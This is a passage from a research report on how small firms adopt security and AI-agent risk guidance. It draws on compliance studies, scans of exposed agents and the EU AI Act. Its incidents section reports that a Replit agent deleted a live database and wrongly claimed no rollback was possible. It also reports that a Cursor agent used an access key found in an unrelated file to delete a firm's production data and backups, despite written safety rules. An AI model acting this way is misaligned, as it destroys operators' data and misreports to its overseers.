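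Certified organisations make fewer claims but report more attacks. In research by Britain Thinks that DSIT cites, 50% of certificate holders said they had been targeted in the past year, compared with 24% of organisations that had never certified. As with larger businesses, certified organisations may attract or notice more attacks. The difference therefore doesn't show that certification causes attacks, and the 92% figure for claims deserves the same caution.

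Incidents can also lead organisations to adopt controls. In the longitudinal survey, organisations that had suffered a harmful incident were 2.5 times as likely to gain the full set of five controls by the next interview as to lose it. For those with no incident, the ratio was 1.1. A survey taken soon after such incidents would therefore count many recently harmed organisations as having good controls, which would make the controls look less effective than they are.

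Microsoft's result has a similar weakness. The company reports 80% fewer compromised accounts among customers with security defaults than among those without, but the customers without them include larger organisations with more complicated systems, which may attract more attackers. A fairer test would track firms' claims before and after a customer starts requiring a certificate, and compare them with the claims of similar firms whose customers don't require one. The first group would have certified because of a customer's decision, so their own carefulness would affect the result much less.

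### What carries over to AI agents

Some protections for agents are similar enough to the five controls that they should reach small firms by the same routes. Every firm with an agent benefits from giving it an account with limited rights, logging its actions and being able to switch it off. A vendor could provide all three by default, and a managed service provider could set them up for dozens of clients without knowing much about each one.

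Security controls don't suit every firm equally. One large manufacturer said it couldn't meet Cyber Essentials because its machines ran on old software. But exceptions like that are fairly easy to describe, and the scheme guards against attacks that are much the same for a bakery as for a law firm. An agent's most expensive mistakes, however, depend on its job. A £50 refund limit is reasonable for a shop that sells saucepans, but it would stop nearly every refund at a furniture shop and almost none at a café.

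A vendor could ask each customer to choose a limit during setup, which would at least make the owner think about it. But the vendor could not assume that 94% of customers would keep a strict default. Two-factor login takes each user a few seconds, while approving every refund would use up much of the time the firm bought the agent to save. Owners would have a good reason to raise or remove the limit, and for some firms that would be the right decision.

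Settings for an AI agent are also harder to check. An assessor can see whether a firewall is on without knowing anything about a firm's customers, but to judge whether £50 is the right refund limit, the assessor would need the firm's refund records and some idea of how its customers behave. And a refund limit would not help a dental practice whose agent only books appointments. That agent's worst mistake might be to offer an appointment next month to a patient whose swollen jaw needs treatment today, and the receptionist is more likely than the vendor to foresee that.

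## Field studies of how small firms comply with rules

Small firms tend to follow specific instructions from someone they deal with, but seldom turn a general duty into an assessment of their own risks. British researchers found this pattern in food businesses in the early 2000s, and later studies of workplace safety and data protection mostly support it. If the pattern also holds for AI, following the NIST AI RMF would require the kitchenware firm to do the kind of work that small firms do worst. Instructions can fail too, especially when the owner thinks they are pointless or expects nobody to check.

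### What owners took compliance to mean

British food law at the time contained two kinds of rule. One kind was specific, such as the requirement that a washbasin have hot and cold water and something to dry hands on. The other kind required owners to carry out a hazard analysis, which meant finding the steps in their own business that were critical to food safety and putting adequate procedures in place. For example, a café owner might notice that cooked chicken sits on the counter for hours and decide how soon staff must put it in the fridge.

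Fairman and Yapp (2004), in *Compliance with food safety legislation in small and micro-businesses*, examined how firms with fewer than 50 staff dealt with food safety rules. They contacted 85 businesses and organisations and fully interviewed 50, including small firms, trade associations, regulators and consumer groups.

The owners generally believed that they complied fully. One takeaway owner said, "We do everything we're told." Some interviews took place on the premises, where the researchers could see the conditions. One shop's ceiling had partly collapsed, and a restaurateur thought hazard analysis was "not necessary". When the researchers raised such problems, the owners replied that they must be complying because the inspector hadn't mentioned them. In *Risk Regulation and Compliance*, Hutter and Amodu (2008) drew on this study and a 2005 article by the researchers who conducted it,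 and concluded that the law had little relevance to what small firms meant by compliance.

In a large food company, specialists find out what the law requires, work out how to meet it and check the results. In the small firms, the local council's inspector did most of this work. The owner decided whether to follow the inspector's instructions, and usually nobody checked the result until the next inspection.

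Fairman and Yapp found the firms through trade associations and enforcement bodies, so they expected their sample to include unusually many of the best and worst firms. Their interviews are good evidence of how some owners think, but not of how many think that way.

### How many caterers had assessed their hazards

The same researchers then studied about 80 catering businesses in England and Wales for *Factors affecting food safety compliance within small and medium-sized enterprises* (Yapp and Fairman, 2006). In addition to getting each owner's account, they read the firm's inspection history and assessed the premises themselves.

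A quarter of the firms had never heard of hazard analysis, and around 42% of owners didn't understand what it meant or what it required of them. About a quarter of all the firms had a written analysis, and about one in eight had ever reviewed it. The law didn't require a written analysis, so firms without one weren't necessarily breaking it, and the share of owners who didn't understand hazard analysis is better evidence of a problem.

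Of the firms, 54% cited lack of time as a barrier and about 20% cited lack of money. Yapp and Fairman argue that these complaints often conceal a lack of knowledge, trust or motivation, since much of food safety is hygienic habits that cost little. They are less convincing on motivation. They judged that all but one of the firms lacked it, so it can't explain why some complied better than others.

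Knowledge is a more useful explanation. Owners who had attended a seminar on hazard analysis or received an advisory visit had put more of the requirements into practice. They may have been keener to comply to begin with, but Yapp and Fairman also describe owners who objected to a rule because they didn't understand the danger behind it, and a publican who judged the temperature of food with a finger.

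The firms with a written analysis had received help from an inspector or a consultant. Inspectors often presented this help as a checklist of points to include, which got the plan written but left owners thinking of it as the inspector's plan. The kitchenware firm could have the same problem. Suppose its managed service provider fills in a risk assessment for the refund agent, and six months later the email lead also lets the agent change delivery addresses, which a thief could use to try to redirect somebody else's parcel. The owner may not realise the assessment is out of date, or may assume the provider will update it.

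### Instructions that owners ignored

In the catering study, 83% of firms decided against complying with at least one requirement because they distrusted the inspectors or the rules. Nearly two-thirds of the firms disagreed with a demand because they thought it had nothing to do with food hygiene. "Well, I don't prepare food on the floor," said a publican whom an inspector had told to replace a cracked tile floor.

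Some also learned that inspectors might not follow up on an instruction. An inspector told one bakery to fit flyscreens over its windows. The bakery hadn't done so by the next inspection, and the person interviewed there said nobody brought it up.

So a specific instruction works better if the owner can see the point of it and expects somebody to come back. An owner told to "keep a log of automated decisions" for the refund agent may see no more point in it than in the flyscreens. Explaining that without a log they can't tell which customers the agent overpaid gives them a reason to keep one.

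The law mattered to most of these owners even when they disagreed with it. Three-quarters were motivated by a legal duty, and two-thirds wanted to protect the business from legal action, bad publicity or unhappy customers. Only 9% felt a moral duty to follow food safety rules. Owners rarely connected the prosecution of another business with faults in their own, so more prosecutions might not have helped much. Pressure from customers could be more effective. One takeaway kept its food hot because customers would soon complain if it was lukewarm.

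### Workplace safety

In 1972 the Robens Report, an official inquiry into British workplace safety, found that businesses were leaving it to inspectors to identify problems. Parliament responded in 1974 with a law that gave businesses the main responsibility for managing their own risks. About thirty years later, Fairman and Yapp described small food businesses as having exactly the attitude that Robens had found.

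*Safety and health in micro and small enterprises in the EU*, from the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), covers 162 firms in nine countries, including the UK. At each firm, researchers interviewed the owner-manager and a worker and watched the firm's activities. Many firms dealt with safety only after something had gone wrong, thought common sense was enough, and underestimated risks to health. The agency selected case studies from a range of sectors, so the results don't show how common these problems are among all small firms. But interviewing workers and observing the firms directly made it harder for owners to give a flattering picture.

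People interviewed about workplace safety can make their practices sound better than they are. Kitching and Smallbone's *Literature Review for the SME Capability to Manage Regulation Project* (2010) describes a large telephone survey whose researchers later met some of the respondents. The researchers suspected that some had exaggerated their commitment to safety because they didn't want to admit to poor practice over the phone.

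Most small businesses used and preferred inspectors as their source of advice, according to *Cultural influences on health and safety attitudes and behaviour in small businesses*, a report from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. The report also identified potential in trade associations, provided they recruited a wider range of members. Their limited membership is a considerable drawback, because the firms that most need advice may be the ones that haven't joined.

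Researchers working for the Institution of Occupational Safety and Health (IOSH), a professional body, found by contrast that the lack of awareness among owners described in earlier studies "was not really borne out". Owners and managers saw the law as an important reason to work safely, although some had trouble getting guidance. But the researchers didn't set out to measure awareness, and an owner can take the law seriously without knowing what it requires, as seems to have been true of the takeaway owner who did everything he or she was told.

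### Data protection since 2018

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and applied to millions of small firms that had given little thought to their customer records. Like hazard analysis, it leaves organisations to work out part of what they should do. For example, a shop that keeps old orders has to decide how long it needs them and how to protect them.

*Are we there yet?* (2018), an interview study of several organisations, found that large organisations and security-conscious small and medium-sized ones generally considered compliance manageable. Others struggled with the breadth of the law, mapping all the data they held, and turning its qualitative recommendations into action. Already having someone with the relevant skills therefore mattered more than a firm's size. A two-person security consultancy might cope better with the NIST AI RMF than a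 furniture shop with 80 staff.

Publicity about the GDPR may have made small firms aware of the law without solving their other problems with compliance. *SMEs and the GDPR*, a draft report on small and medium-sized firms, says that they lacked capacity more than awareness. They wanted templates and practical guides, and many were sceptical of consultants. Many also thought the GDPR was "done and settled", although a firm's duties continue for as long as it holds personal data. These firms resemble the caterers who wrote a hazard analysis and never reviewed it. GDPR.eu's *Millions of small businesses aren’t GDPR compliant, our survey finds* (2019), which surveyed 716 small business leaders in Spain, the UK, France and Ireland, also reports loose adherence to important provisions a year after the law took effect.

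Most owners in the food studies relied on an inspector, but few small firms ever meet anyone from the data protection regulator, so they rely on others. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), commissioned 20 interviews with organisations of various sizes in the winter of 2023–24. In the resulting *Overview of data controller qualitative interview findings*, an agricultural engineering company says its main source of guidance is its software, "because they update us as to what the new legislation is", and a vehicle leasing company gets its guidance from the finance company it deals with. Many of the organisations had visited the ICO's website, but some found the guidance there too technical.

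Firms that rely on a supplier may also assume that the supplier has worked out how to comply. For the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2024*, researchers interviewed people at 112 businesses, which weren't a representative sample, about data protection, sending data abroad, and potentially high-risk uses of personal data. Those that sent data abroad needed a legal mechanism for doing so. The UK government's *Phase 2 Evaluation of the implementation of IDTAs* found that the smaller ones in particular tended to choose whichever mechanism their clients or suppliers preferred, because they assumed that the client or the IT supplier had done the necessary checks.

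That assumption may be correct when the supplier can see the risk. For example, a software company knows which country its servers are in. But the vendor of the refund agent doesn't know that one of the kitchenware firm's customers is a hotel that often orders 60 pans and returns half of them, a pattern an agent could easily mistake for fraud.

Several businesses told the UK government's researchers that they would rather receive information than look for it, and participants wanted guidance suited to their sector and size. These preferences don't establish that tailored guidance would change what firms do, but they are consistent with the food studies, in which owners ignored the internet and waited for the inspector. Owners in 2026 are much more likely to search online or ask a chatbot, but they still need to know that there is something to ask about.

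### Firms that comply without being told

Some small firms meet a legal requirement without instructions from an inspector or detailed knowledge of the law. Kitching and Smallbone attribute this to professional standards, competition, concern for reputation and, in some cases, an owner's paternalistic attitude to staff. An accountant may keep clients' records confidential because the profession expects it, whatever the GDPR requires. A charity for people with sight loss told the ICO's interviewers that the new law had sounded frightening until the charity realised it was "already doing it all", and the main change was that it now kept a record.

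Similarly, the bookkeeper at the kitchenware firm might match the agent's refunds to orders because she would have checked a new employee's refunds.

Kitching and Smallbone also describe research on a very specific rule, the UK minimum wage, introduced in 1999. Small employers responded in many ways, such as raising prices, cutting hours, or accepting lower profits. In fiercely competitive industries, researchers found some small clothing manufacturers and restaurants breaking the law, though these employers didn't need help to interpret it. A clear instruction to have a person approve every refund could also fail because of its cost.

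The pattern from the food studies is therefore a tendency, and it seems strongest when the risk is unfamiliar and the owner has no professional habit to rely on. Almost everyone is unfamiliar with agents, but paying out too much money is a familiar risk.

### Payment cards and the risks a firm can hand over

The card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, binds merchants through their contracts. It has 12 main requirements and hundreds of more detailed ones, covering areas such as encryption, access rights and testing. A small shop that stores its customers' card numbers has to deal with a large part of the standard, but it can avoid much of that work by not storing them.

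The shop can instead send customers to a payment company's page to enter their card details. The numbers then never pass through the shop's systems, and the shop can usually complete a much shorter self-assessment. The owner doesn't have to get better at assessing risk, because the shop no longer holds the data a thief would want.

The shop still has some duties of its own, so an easier assessment does not prove that it has become safe. It must choose a payment company that meets the standard and protect its own website, because an attacker who takes over the site could send customers to a fake payment page. It is also responsible for any card numbers that staff write down during telephone orders.

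Handing card data to a payment company does little to control an agent that issues refunds. The kitchenware firm's agent can send £400 to the wrong customer without seeing a card number, because the payment company carries out any refund the firm's account requests. The firm never wanted to keep card data, so it loses nothing by handing it over, but giving up the authority to issue refunds would defeat the purpose of buying the agent.

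A vendor could take over parts of an agent's risk, as payment companies took over the handling of card numbers. For example, it could keep the agent's passwords on its own systems so that the kitchenware firm has none to lose. The firm would still decide which customers deserve a refund.

### Written plans and changed practice

A firm can have the right documents without doing what they describe. A trade association told Fairman and Yapp that small businesses believe "if they have the paperwork they're OK". The researchers saw that businesses with a pest control contract didn't read the contractor's reports, even one warning of an infestation. The kitchenware firm could likewise file its managed service provider's monthly report on the agent unread, even when the second page shows that refunds have doubled.

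Other evidence links written assessments to better practice. The GDPR requires an impact assessment before some risky uses of personal data. In the UK government's *Impact of GDPR on cyber security outcomes*, organisations that had done such an assessment were more likely to have improved their cyber security in the previous three years. The assessment may have revealed weaknesses that the organisation then fixed. But organisations that had suffered a security incident were also more likely to have improved, and the two groups overlapped, so an incident could have prompted both the assessment and the improvements. The study also covered large businesses and public bodies, which makes it weak evidence about a firm of 12 people.

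The same question applies to certificates for management systems. Like ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO 14001 (environmental management) require an organisation to document how it works and submit to audits. An audit should at least catch a plan that nobody has reviewed, as with half of the written hazard analyses in the catering study. It could also encourage a firm to produce a tidy record of a review shortly before the auditor arrives. None of these food or data protection studies examined ISO certificates, so they don't show how often either happens.

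Small firms have particular difficulty with management systems. Only 16% of the businesses that Yapp and Fairman visited had an effective one, which could be as simple as regular staff meetings and a manager responsible for food safety. Most of the businesses that had one employed more than 50 staff. In a firm of 12, much of the system depends on what the owner remembers to ask about. A consultant could write procedures for the kitchenware firm in a week, but the weekly check would probably stop if the bookkeeper went on leave for a month.

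### The AI RMF compared with a checklist

The results on hazard analysis are most relevant to the NIST AI RMF, because its Map function involves much the same work. Hutter and Amodu warn that leaving businesses to work out how to manage their own risks generally suits large companies with plenty of information and resources. The caterers struggled with hazard analysis even though the law required it and an inspector visited them, whereas the AI RMF is voluntary and NIST will not inspect the refund agent.

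Some of an agent's mistakes cost the owner money, which makes them easier to notice than a dirty kitchen. If the agent pays refunds twice, the loss appears in the firm's accounts, where the bookkeeper has good reason to look for it. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund may shop elsewhere without complaining. The owner will probably find the overpayments without a framework, so guidance would add more by getting her to check the refusals.

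A checklist could tell the owner, in one line, to read ten of the agent's refusals every week. The food studies suggest that an owner is more likely to follow such an instruction than to think of it while working through the Map function. EU-OSHA's *Occupational safety and health in micro and small enterprises* likewise recommends solutions that small firms can easily apply, alongside stronger inspections. But a checklist covers only the risks its author foresaw. A list written for agents that answer email would not mention delivery addresses, so the kitchenware firm could complete every item and still send a customer's order to a thief.

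An adviser who knows the firm, from a trade association or the managed service provider, could fill that gap by sitting with the email team for an hour, asking what the agent can do now that it couldn't do last year, and writing down two or three checks. The adviser would also have to come back, or the checks could fall out of use, as the bakery's flyscreens did.

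## Incidents and scans of agents run by small operators

In the two best-documented accidents involving a small operator's agent, one in July 2025 and one in April 2026, the agent deleted a live database. In each case, only a supplier could have added the most useful missing control, and the supplier did so afterwards. Internet scans have also found tens of thousands of self-hosted agents that anyone online can reach, even though the most popular self-hosted agent prevents this by default. Neither the accidents nor the scans can show how often small firms' agents cause harm.

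### Jason Lemkin's database

Jason Lemkin, a software investor and founder, spent 12 days in July 2025 building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. The app's database held business executives' contact details, according to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. After about nine days, the agent deleted the database. It could do this because Replit used one database for previews, testing and production (the live version of an app), as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains.

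Lemkin noticed the loss himself. The agent's output stated that a rollback was impossible, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. The app was only a demo, though heise online reports that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. An owner who believed the agent's message might have given up on recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post reproduced by LatestLY. Replit began separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund, according to NDTV.

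Separate databases would have prevented the deletion, and only Replit could provide them. The NIST AI RMF isn't that detailed, but its recommendations include contingency plans for failures in third-party AI. Keeping a weekly copy of the contacts outside Replit would have been such a plan. Lemkin could probably have done this, but a less technical owner would have had little reason to suspect that the test and live versions shared a database.

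### PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that sells booking software to car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's test environment. The founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access key it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

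Crane publicly alerted Railway's executives within ten minutes, but the newest backup he could use was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware.

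Many of the rental businesses were also small firms, and the agent wasn't theirs. Better guidance on deploying agents would have helped them only if it had reached PocketOS or Railway.

Crane says he created the key to manage web domains and had no warning that it could delete data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Most of the narrower keys he describes limit which projects or environments they can reach, not which actions they can take. If PocketOS needed the key for its live website's domains, even a narrower one might have been able to delete the live data.

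A delay on deletions would have limited the harm whichever key the agent found. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but deletion requests sent directly by software took effect immediately. Railway has since added the delay to those requests and to the deletion of backups. PocketOS couldn't have turned on the delay itself, but it could have kept a recent copy of its data with another company, which would again have counted as a contingency plan under the NIST framework.

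PocketOS was already following some of its vendor's advice. Crane says the firm had written explicit safety rules into its project settings, and that Cursor's instructions to the model ruled out irreversible commands the user hadn't requested. When he asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. That list is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume, because the model generated it afterwards. But the deletion shows that the written rules didn't stop the agent, and Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". PocketOS had therefore reached the "use" step, and perhaps changed its practice, without removing this risk.

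According to Crane, Cursor also recommends human approval for privileged operations, which is close to what NIST means by human oversight. An approval step that the agent couldn't bypass would have given someone a chance to refuse the deletion. Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS had enabled one.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes part of the loss to PocketOS's decision to give the agent access to its live system. Crane's account suggests that nobody meant to give it that access, but leaving a key in a file the agent can read has much the same effect. Similarly, if the kitchenware firm's email lead saved the payment company's access key in a folder the refund agent can open, the agent might be able to issue refunds without going through the settings that contain the £50 limit.

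Crane's post led at least one other Railway customer to improve its backups, without any framework being involved. In sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a customer reports adding a second kind of backup after reading the post.

### Leaked keys at Moltbook

An agent's owner can also suffer when the agent itself works properly. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched in late January 2026. Within days, a misconfigured database exposed the records of more than 32,000 agents, including access keys and private messages, according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026).

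Stricter access rules on the database would have prevented the leak, and only Moltbook could set them. The agents' owners could replace the leaked keys, but they couldn't undo the exposure of the private messages. A firm with a policy on outside suppliers, which NIST asks for, might have kept its agent off a website that was only a few days old. It is unclear how many of the owners were businesses, so Moltbook is weaker evidence about small firms than PocketOS is.

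### Which accidents become public

Lemkin and Crane are both software founders who had an audience. Both were using coding agents, and both drew a reply from a chief executive. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within a week, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). A plumber whose agent double-books a week of jobs would probably apologise to the customers and never write about it. Publicity may also have helped with recovery, since a supplier has more reason to search for lost data when millions of people are watching. The published cases could therefore make recovery look easier than it usually is.

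They also over-represent sudden, total failures. If the kitchenware firm's agent overpays customers by £200 a month, no journalist will cover it. An undo button would help little with such losses, because the bookkeeper first has to find the errors.

Incident databases that rely on news reports are subject to the same selection, and they may omit details that a study of guidance would need. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) names the company, the tool and the model, and gives the length of the outage. It doesn't mention how many people work at PocketOS or whether the company used a risk framework. Without those details, a researcher can't compare firms that followed guidance with firms that didn't.

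### How scanners count exposed agents

Scans can detect agents whose owners never speak publicly. A scanning company sends requests to public internet addresses and checks whether the replies match known software. Hinton (2026) points out in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* that one such company, Censys, has an interest in the results because it sells tools for finding exposed systems.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counts exposed copies of OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own machines and connect to services such as email and calendars. Censys searched for the title of the control panel's web page and found 21,639 exposed copies on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier.

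A stranger can reach an "exposed" panel but can't necessarily use it. Most of the panels Censys found still required an access token. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* cites scans from around the same time that found just over 900 panels with no login.

OpenClaw accepts connections only from its own machine by default, and its documentation recommends a secure tunnel for remote access. On instances exposed to the internet, somebody must have changed the setting or installed the software in a way that overrode it. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, attributes the exposure to faulty container settings, cloud deployment and users' own choices. Most Microsoft customers left their security defaults on, but those only added a login step. OpenClaw's default prevents owners from reaching the agent from another device, which many want to do.

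### Did exposure fall after the warnings?

CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that the number of exposed copies of OpenClaw fell about 53%, from 135,000 in February to 63,070 on 31 March, and attributes the fall partly to security warnings. The comparison is unreliable because the February figure comes from another company, SecurityScorecard, and the March figure comes from a search of Censys data that covered only four network ports, the numbered channels through which software accepts connections. Another scan, *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, found only 47% of its 17,470 copies on OpenClaw's usual port. If the same was true of all exposed copies in March, the full count would have been about 133,000, close to the February figure.

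Counts from a single company are easier to compare. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives Censys figures for January and April, and *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026) gives one for July. The February count of 40,214 comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*.

| Date in 2026 | Scanning company | Exposed copies of OpenClaw | Reported by |
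|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Censys | 2 | Pogorelec |
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Censys |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214, on 28,663 addresses | Infosecurity Magazine |
| February peak | SecurityScorecard | 135,000 | CyberDesserts |
| Late March | Not named | Over 500,000 | *ASTELD* |
| 31 March | Censys (four ports) | 63,070 | CyberDesserts |
| 7 April | Censys | 85,478 | Pogorelec |
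| July | Censys | Over 54,000 | Sabin |

Censys found far more exposed OpenClaw agents in early April than in January, despite the warnings in between. The number had fallen by more than a third by July. Some owners may have secured their agents, but others may have lost interest in OpenClaw. CyberDesserts notes that an agent disappears from the count when its owner closes the port, but it keeps all its permissions.

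AI software as a whole is still becoming more exposed. Censys counted 267,915 addresses running any of 44 AI-related products in July 2026, 63% more than in October 2025. Roughly half of the increase came from OpenClaw's control panel, which didn't exist in October. The most exposed product was n8n, which connects AI agents to other services and stores the passwords and keys for those services. Of the 113,926 exposed n8n servers, about 77,000 ran a version with at least one recently disclosed critical flaw, though that doesn't prove an attacker could exploit the flaw on any particular server. The totals also depend on the method, and a preview of the same report gave more than 294,000 addresses (Censys, 2026).

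Attacks may do more than warnings to persuade owners to act. Pogorelec describes exposed servers running Cleo's file-transfer software. About 1.9% of them upgraded in a typical month. Then attackers exploited two critical flaws and a ransomware gang claimed responsibility. By January 2025, 63% of the servers still appearing in scans had moved to a newer version. But Geller (2026), in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow*, writes that disclosures and hacking campaigns had made little difference across the exposed systems in the Censys report.

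### A year of scans of model servers

The most detailed scans cover Ollama, software for running a language model on one's own machine. An Ollama server can supply the model for an agent but isn't an agent itself. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned every public IPv4 address (the older and more common type) each day from February 2025 to February 2026. They counted an address as exposed if it returned the reply they expected from Ollama.

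The daily count rose from 10,473 to 16,821 in April 2025, fell to about 11,500 by July, and recovered to 16,059 by the end of the scans. The addresses turned over rapidly. The scans found 152,137 different addresses over the year, and 26% of them appeared on only one day.

For one flaw, the share of servers running a version older than the fix fell from 61% to 41% in two months, mostly because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software. Xu and colleagues followed individual addresses for five flaws and found that at most 2.9% of those with an old version had upgraded by the end of the study. That figure is probably too low, because an owner who rebuilds a server at a new address counts as one departure and one arrival. Still, 2.9% is far below the 57% in the German trial of website notices.

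Like OpenClaw, Ollama accepts only local connections when installed the ordinary way. But following the standard instructions for its official container image opens it to outside connections, and many tutorials tell users to do the same. Ollama also has no built-in login, so a small firm could follow the instructions correctly and still end up with an open server.

### Hobbyists, firms and missing totals

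A scan finds an address but doesn't identify its owner. Xu and colleagues looked up the names registered for the addresses in their scan and found none for 57%. About 24% had names that pointed to cloud or hosting companies, 10% to home broadband or telecoms companies, and 9% to custom domains. A custom domain is the best sign of a business, but many hobbyists have one too.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, also studied exposed Ollama servers but sorted them by type of network. It placed 56% of 175,108 servers on telecoms networks, which include home broadband, and couldn't classify 19%. The share of such servers on home and telecoms connections is therefore a tenth or more than half, depending on the method. Neither figure separates sole traders working from home from people running servers for personal use. Nearly half of the servers advertised models that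 could operate other software, as an agent does, but that doesn't show that anyone had connected those models to a business's accounts.

Hosting companies know more about who runs an agent, because they have a billing name for each customer. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found that 98.6% of the OpenClaw copies it identified were on cloud or hosting networks, and it suggests that the hosts notify affected customers. The hosts could also count how many of those customers have business accounts, which would give a first estimate of how many exposed agents belong to firms.

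Even that would not give a rate, because scans miss every agent that isn't exposed. There is no reliable total for OpenClaw installations, so the 54,000 panels found in July could be 18% of 300,000 or less than 2% of 3 million. The database deletions can't be turned into a rate either, because DSIT's survey found too few firms with agents to show how many small firms were using coding agents like Lemkin's or Crane's. If 10,000 were, two lost databases in a year would be a serious warning, but if half a million were, such losses might be less common than losses from failed hard drives.

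## Laws and government guidance for small operators

Few laws encourage small firms to use the AI risk frameworks. The EU's AI Act imposes few duties on a firm whose agent answers email and issues refunds, and its stricter duties depend on what the agent does, regardless of the firm's size. Colorado passed a law that gave firms a legal defence if they followed the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, but repealed the law before enforcing it. Governments have also published guidance on agents, but the most detailed document is nearly 30 pages long and is written for organisations with a technical team.

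### Who counts as a deployer in the EU

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. It can cover a firm outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of its AI, so the kitchenware firm should assume the Act applies if its agent emails customers in France.

NIST and ISO/IEC leave it unclear whether a firm that buys an agent is a deployer. But under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a firm is a deployer if it decides what to use the AI for and how, even if it has no technical control. The kitchenware firm meets that test although the vendor runs the software, and would still meet it if the managed service provider operated the agent on the firm's behalf. A freelancer who uses an agent for work is also a deployer, but the email lead isn't a separate one because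 she works under the firm's instructions.

A firm becomes a provider, with different duties, if it develops an agent, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. This applies even if nobody else uses the agent. Some of the UK firms that told DSIT they had built or commissioned their own agents would probably be providers if the Act covered them.

### What the refund agent triggers

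The kitchenware firm's one general duty as a deployer concerns AI literacy. Since February 2025 the Act had required firms to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened this duty from 27 July 2026. Firms must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. An hour spent showing the email team and the bookkeeper what the agent gets wrong would be a reasonable start. The duty also covers outsiders who operate the agent for the firm, such as the managed service provider's staff.

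Customers have more to gain from a rule that took effect on 2 August 2026, which requires an AI system that deals directly with people to tell them that it is AI, unless that is obvious. The duty falls on the provider, so the vendor has to build the notice into the agent. The European Commission mentions agents that manage correspondence, and says an agent should also disclose whom it is acting for. A reply is exempt only if a person has properly reviewed and sent it, so it isn't enough that staff are able to step in.

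Issuing refunds and updating the accounts trigger no further duties under the Act. Consumer law separately requires the operator to pay any refund it owes, whether a person or an agent refused the request.

The position changes if the firm gives the agent other work.

| Task | Main duty under the AI Act | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer customers' emails | Tell people they are dealing with AI | Vendor | 2 August 2026 |
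| Issue refunds and update the accounts | Nothing specific | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Make an advert with a fake video of a celebrity | Disclose that the video is artificial | Firm | 2 August 2026 |
| Sort job applications | Duties for high-risk AI | Vendor and firm | 2 December 2027 |
| Score customers' credit before letting them pay in instalments | Duties for high-risk AI | Vendor and firm | 2 December 2027 |

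The last two dates were originally 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities that firms would need weren't ready.

### When a small firm's AI is high-risk

Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended use. The list of high-risk uses includes employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing. A narrow exception covers systems that don't materially influence a decision, but according to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system on the list that profiles people can never use it. Angene writes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026) that a recruitment tool may be high-risk even if a human makes the final choice. If an agent ranks 80 applicants for a packing job and the owner picks one of the top five, the agent has ruled out 75 people even though the owner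 made the final choice.

From December 2027, a firm of any size that uses such a system will have to follow the vendor's instructions and put a person with the right competence, training and authority in charge of oversight. It must monitor the system and keep any logs under its control for at least six months. If the firm has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using it and inform the vendor and the regulator. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out these duties and also says the firm must tell applicants about the system.

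Much of this is close to what NIST recommends, including a named person, regular checks and a way to stop the system. So the Act will bring some of the framework's content to small firms that have never heard of NIST, but only for high-risk uses. The £50 refund limit and the bookkeeper's weekly check remain voluntary.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight. A firm needs to show who reviews the system's work, what makes that person intervene, whom they tell, and what happened when the system misbehaved. The paperwork needn't be long, and the kitchenware firm could cover it with half a page and a log.

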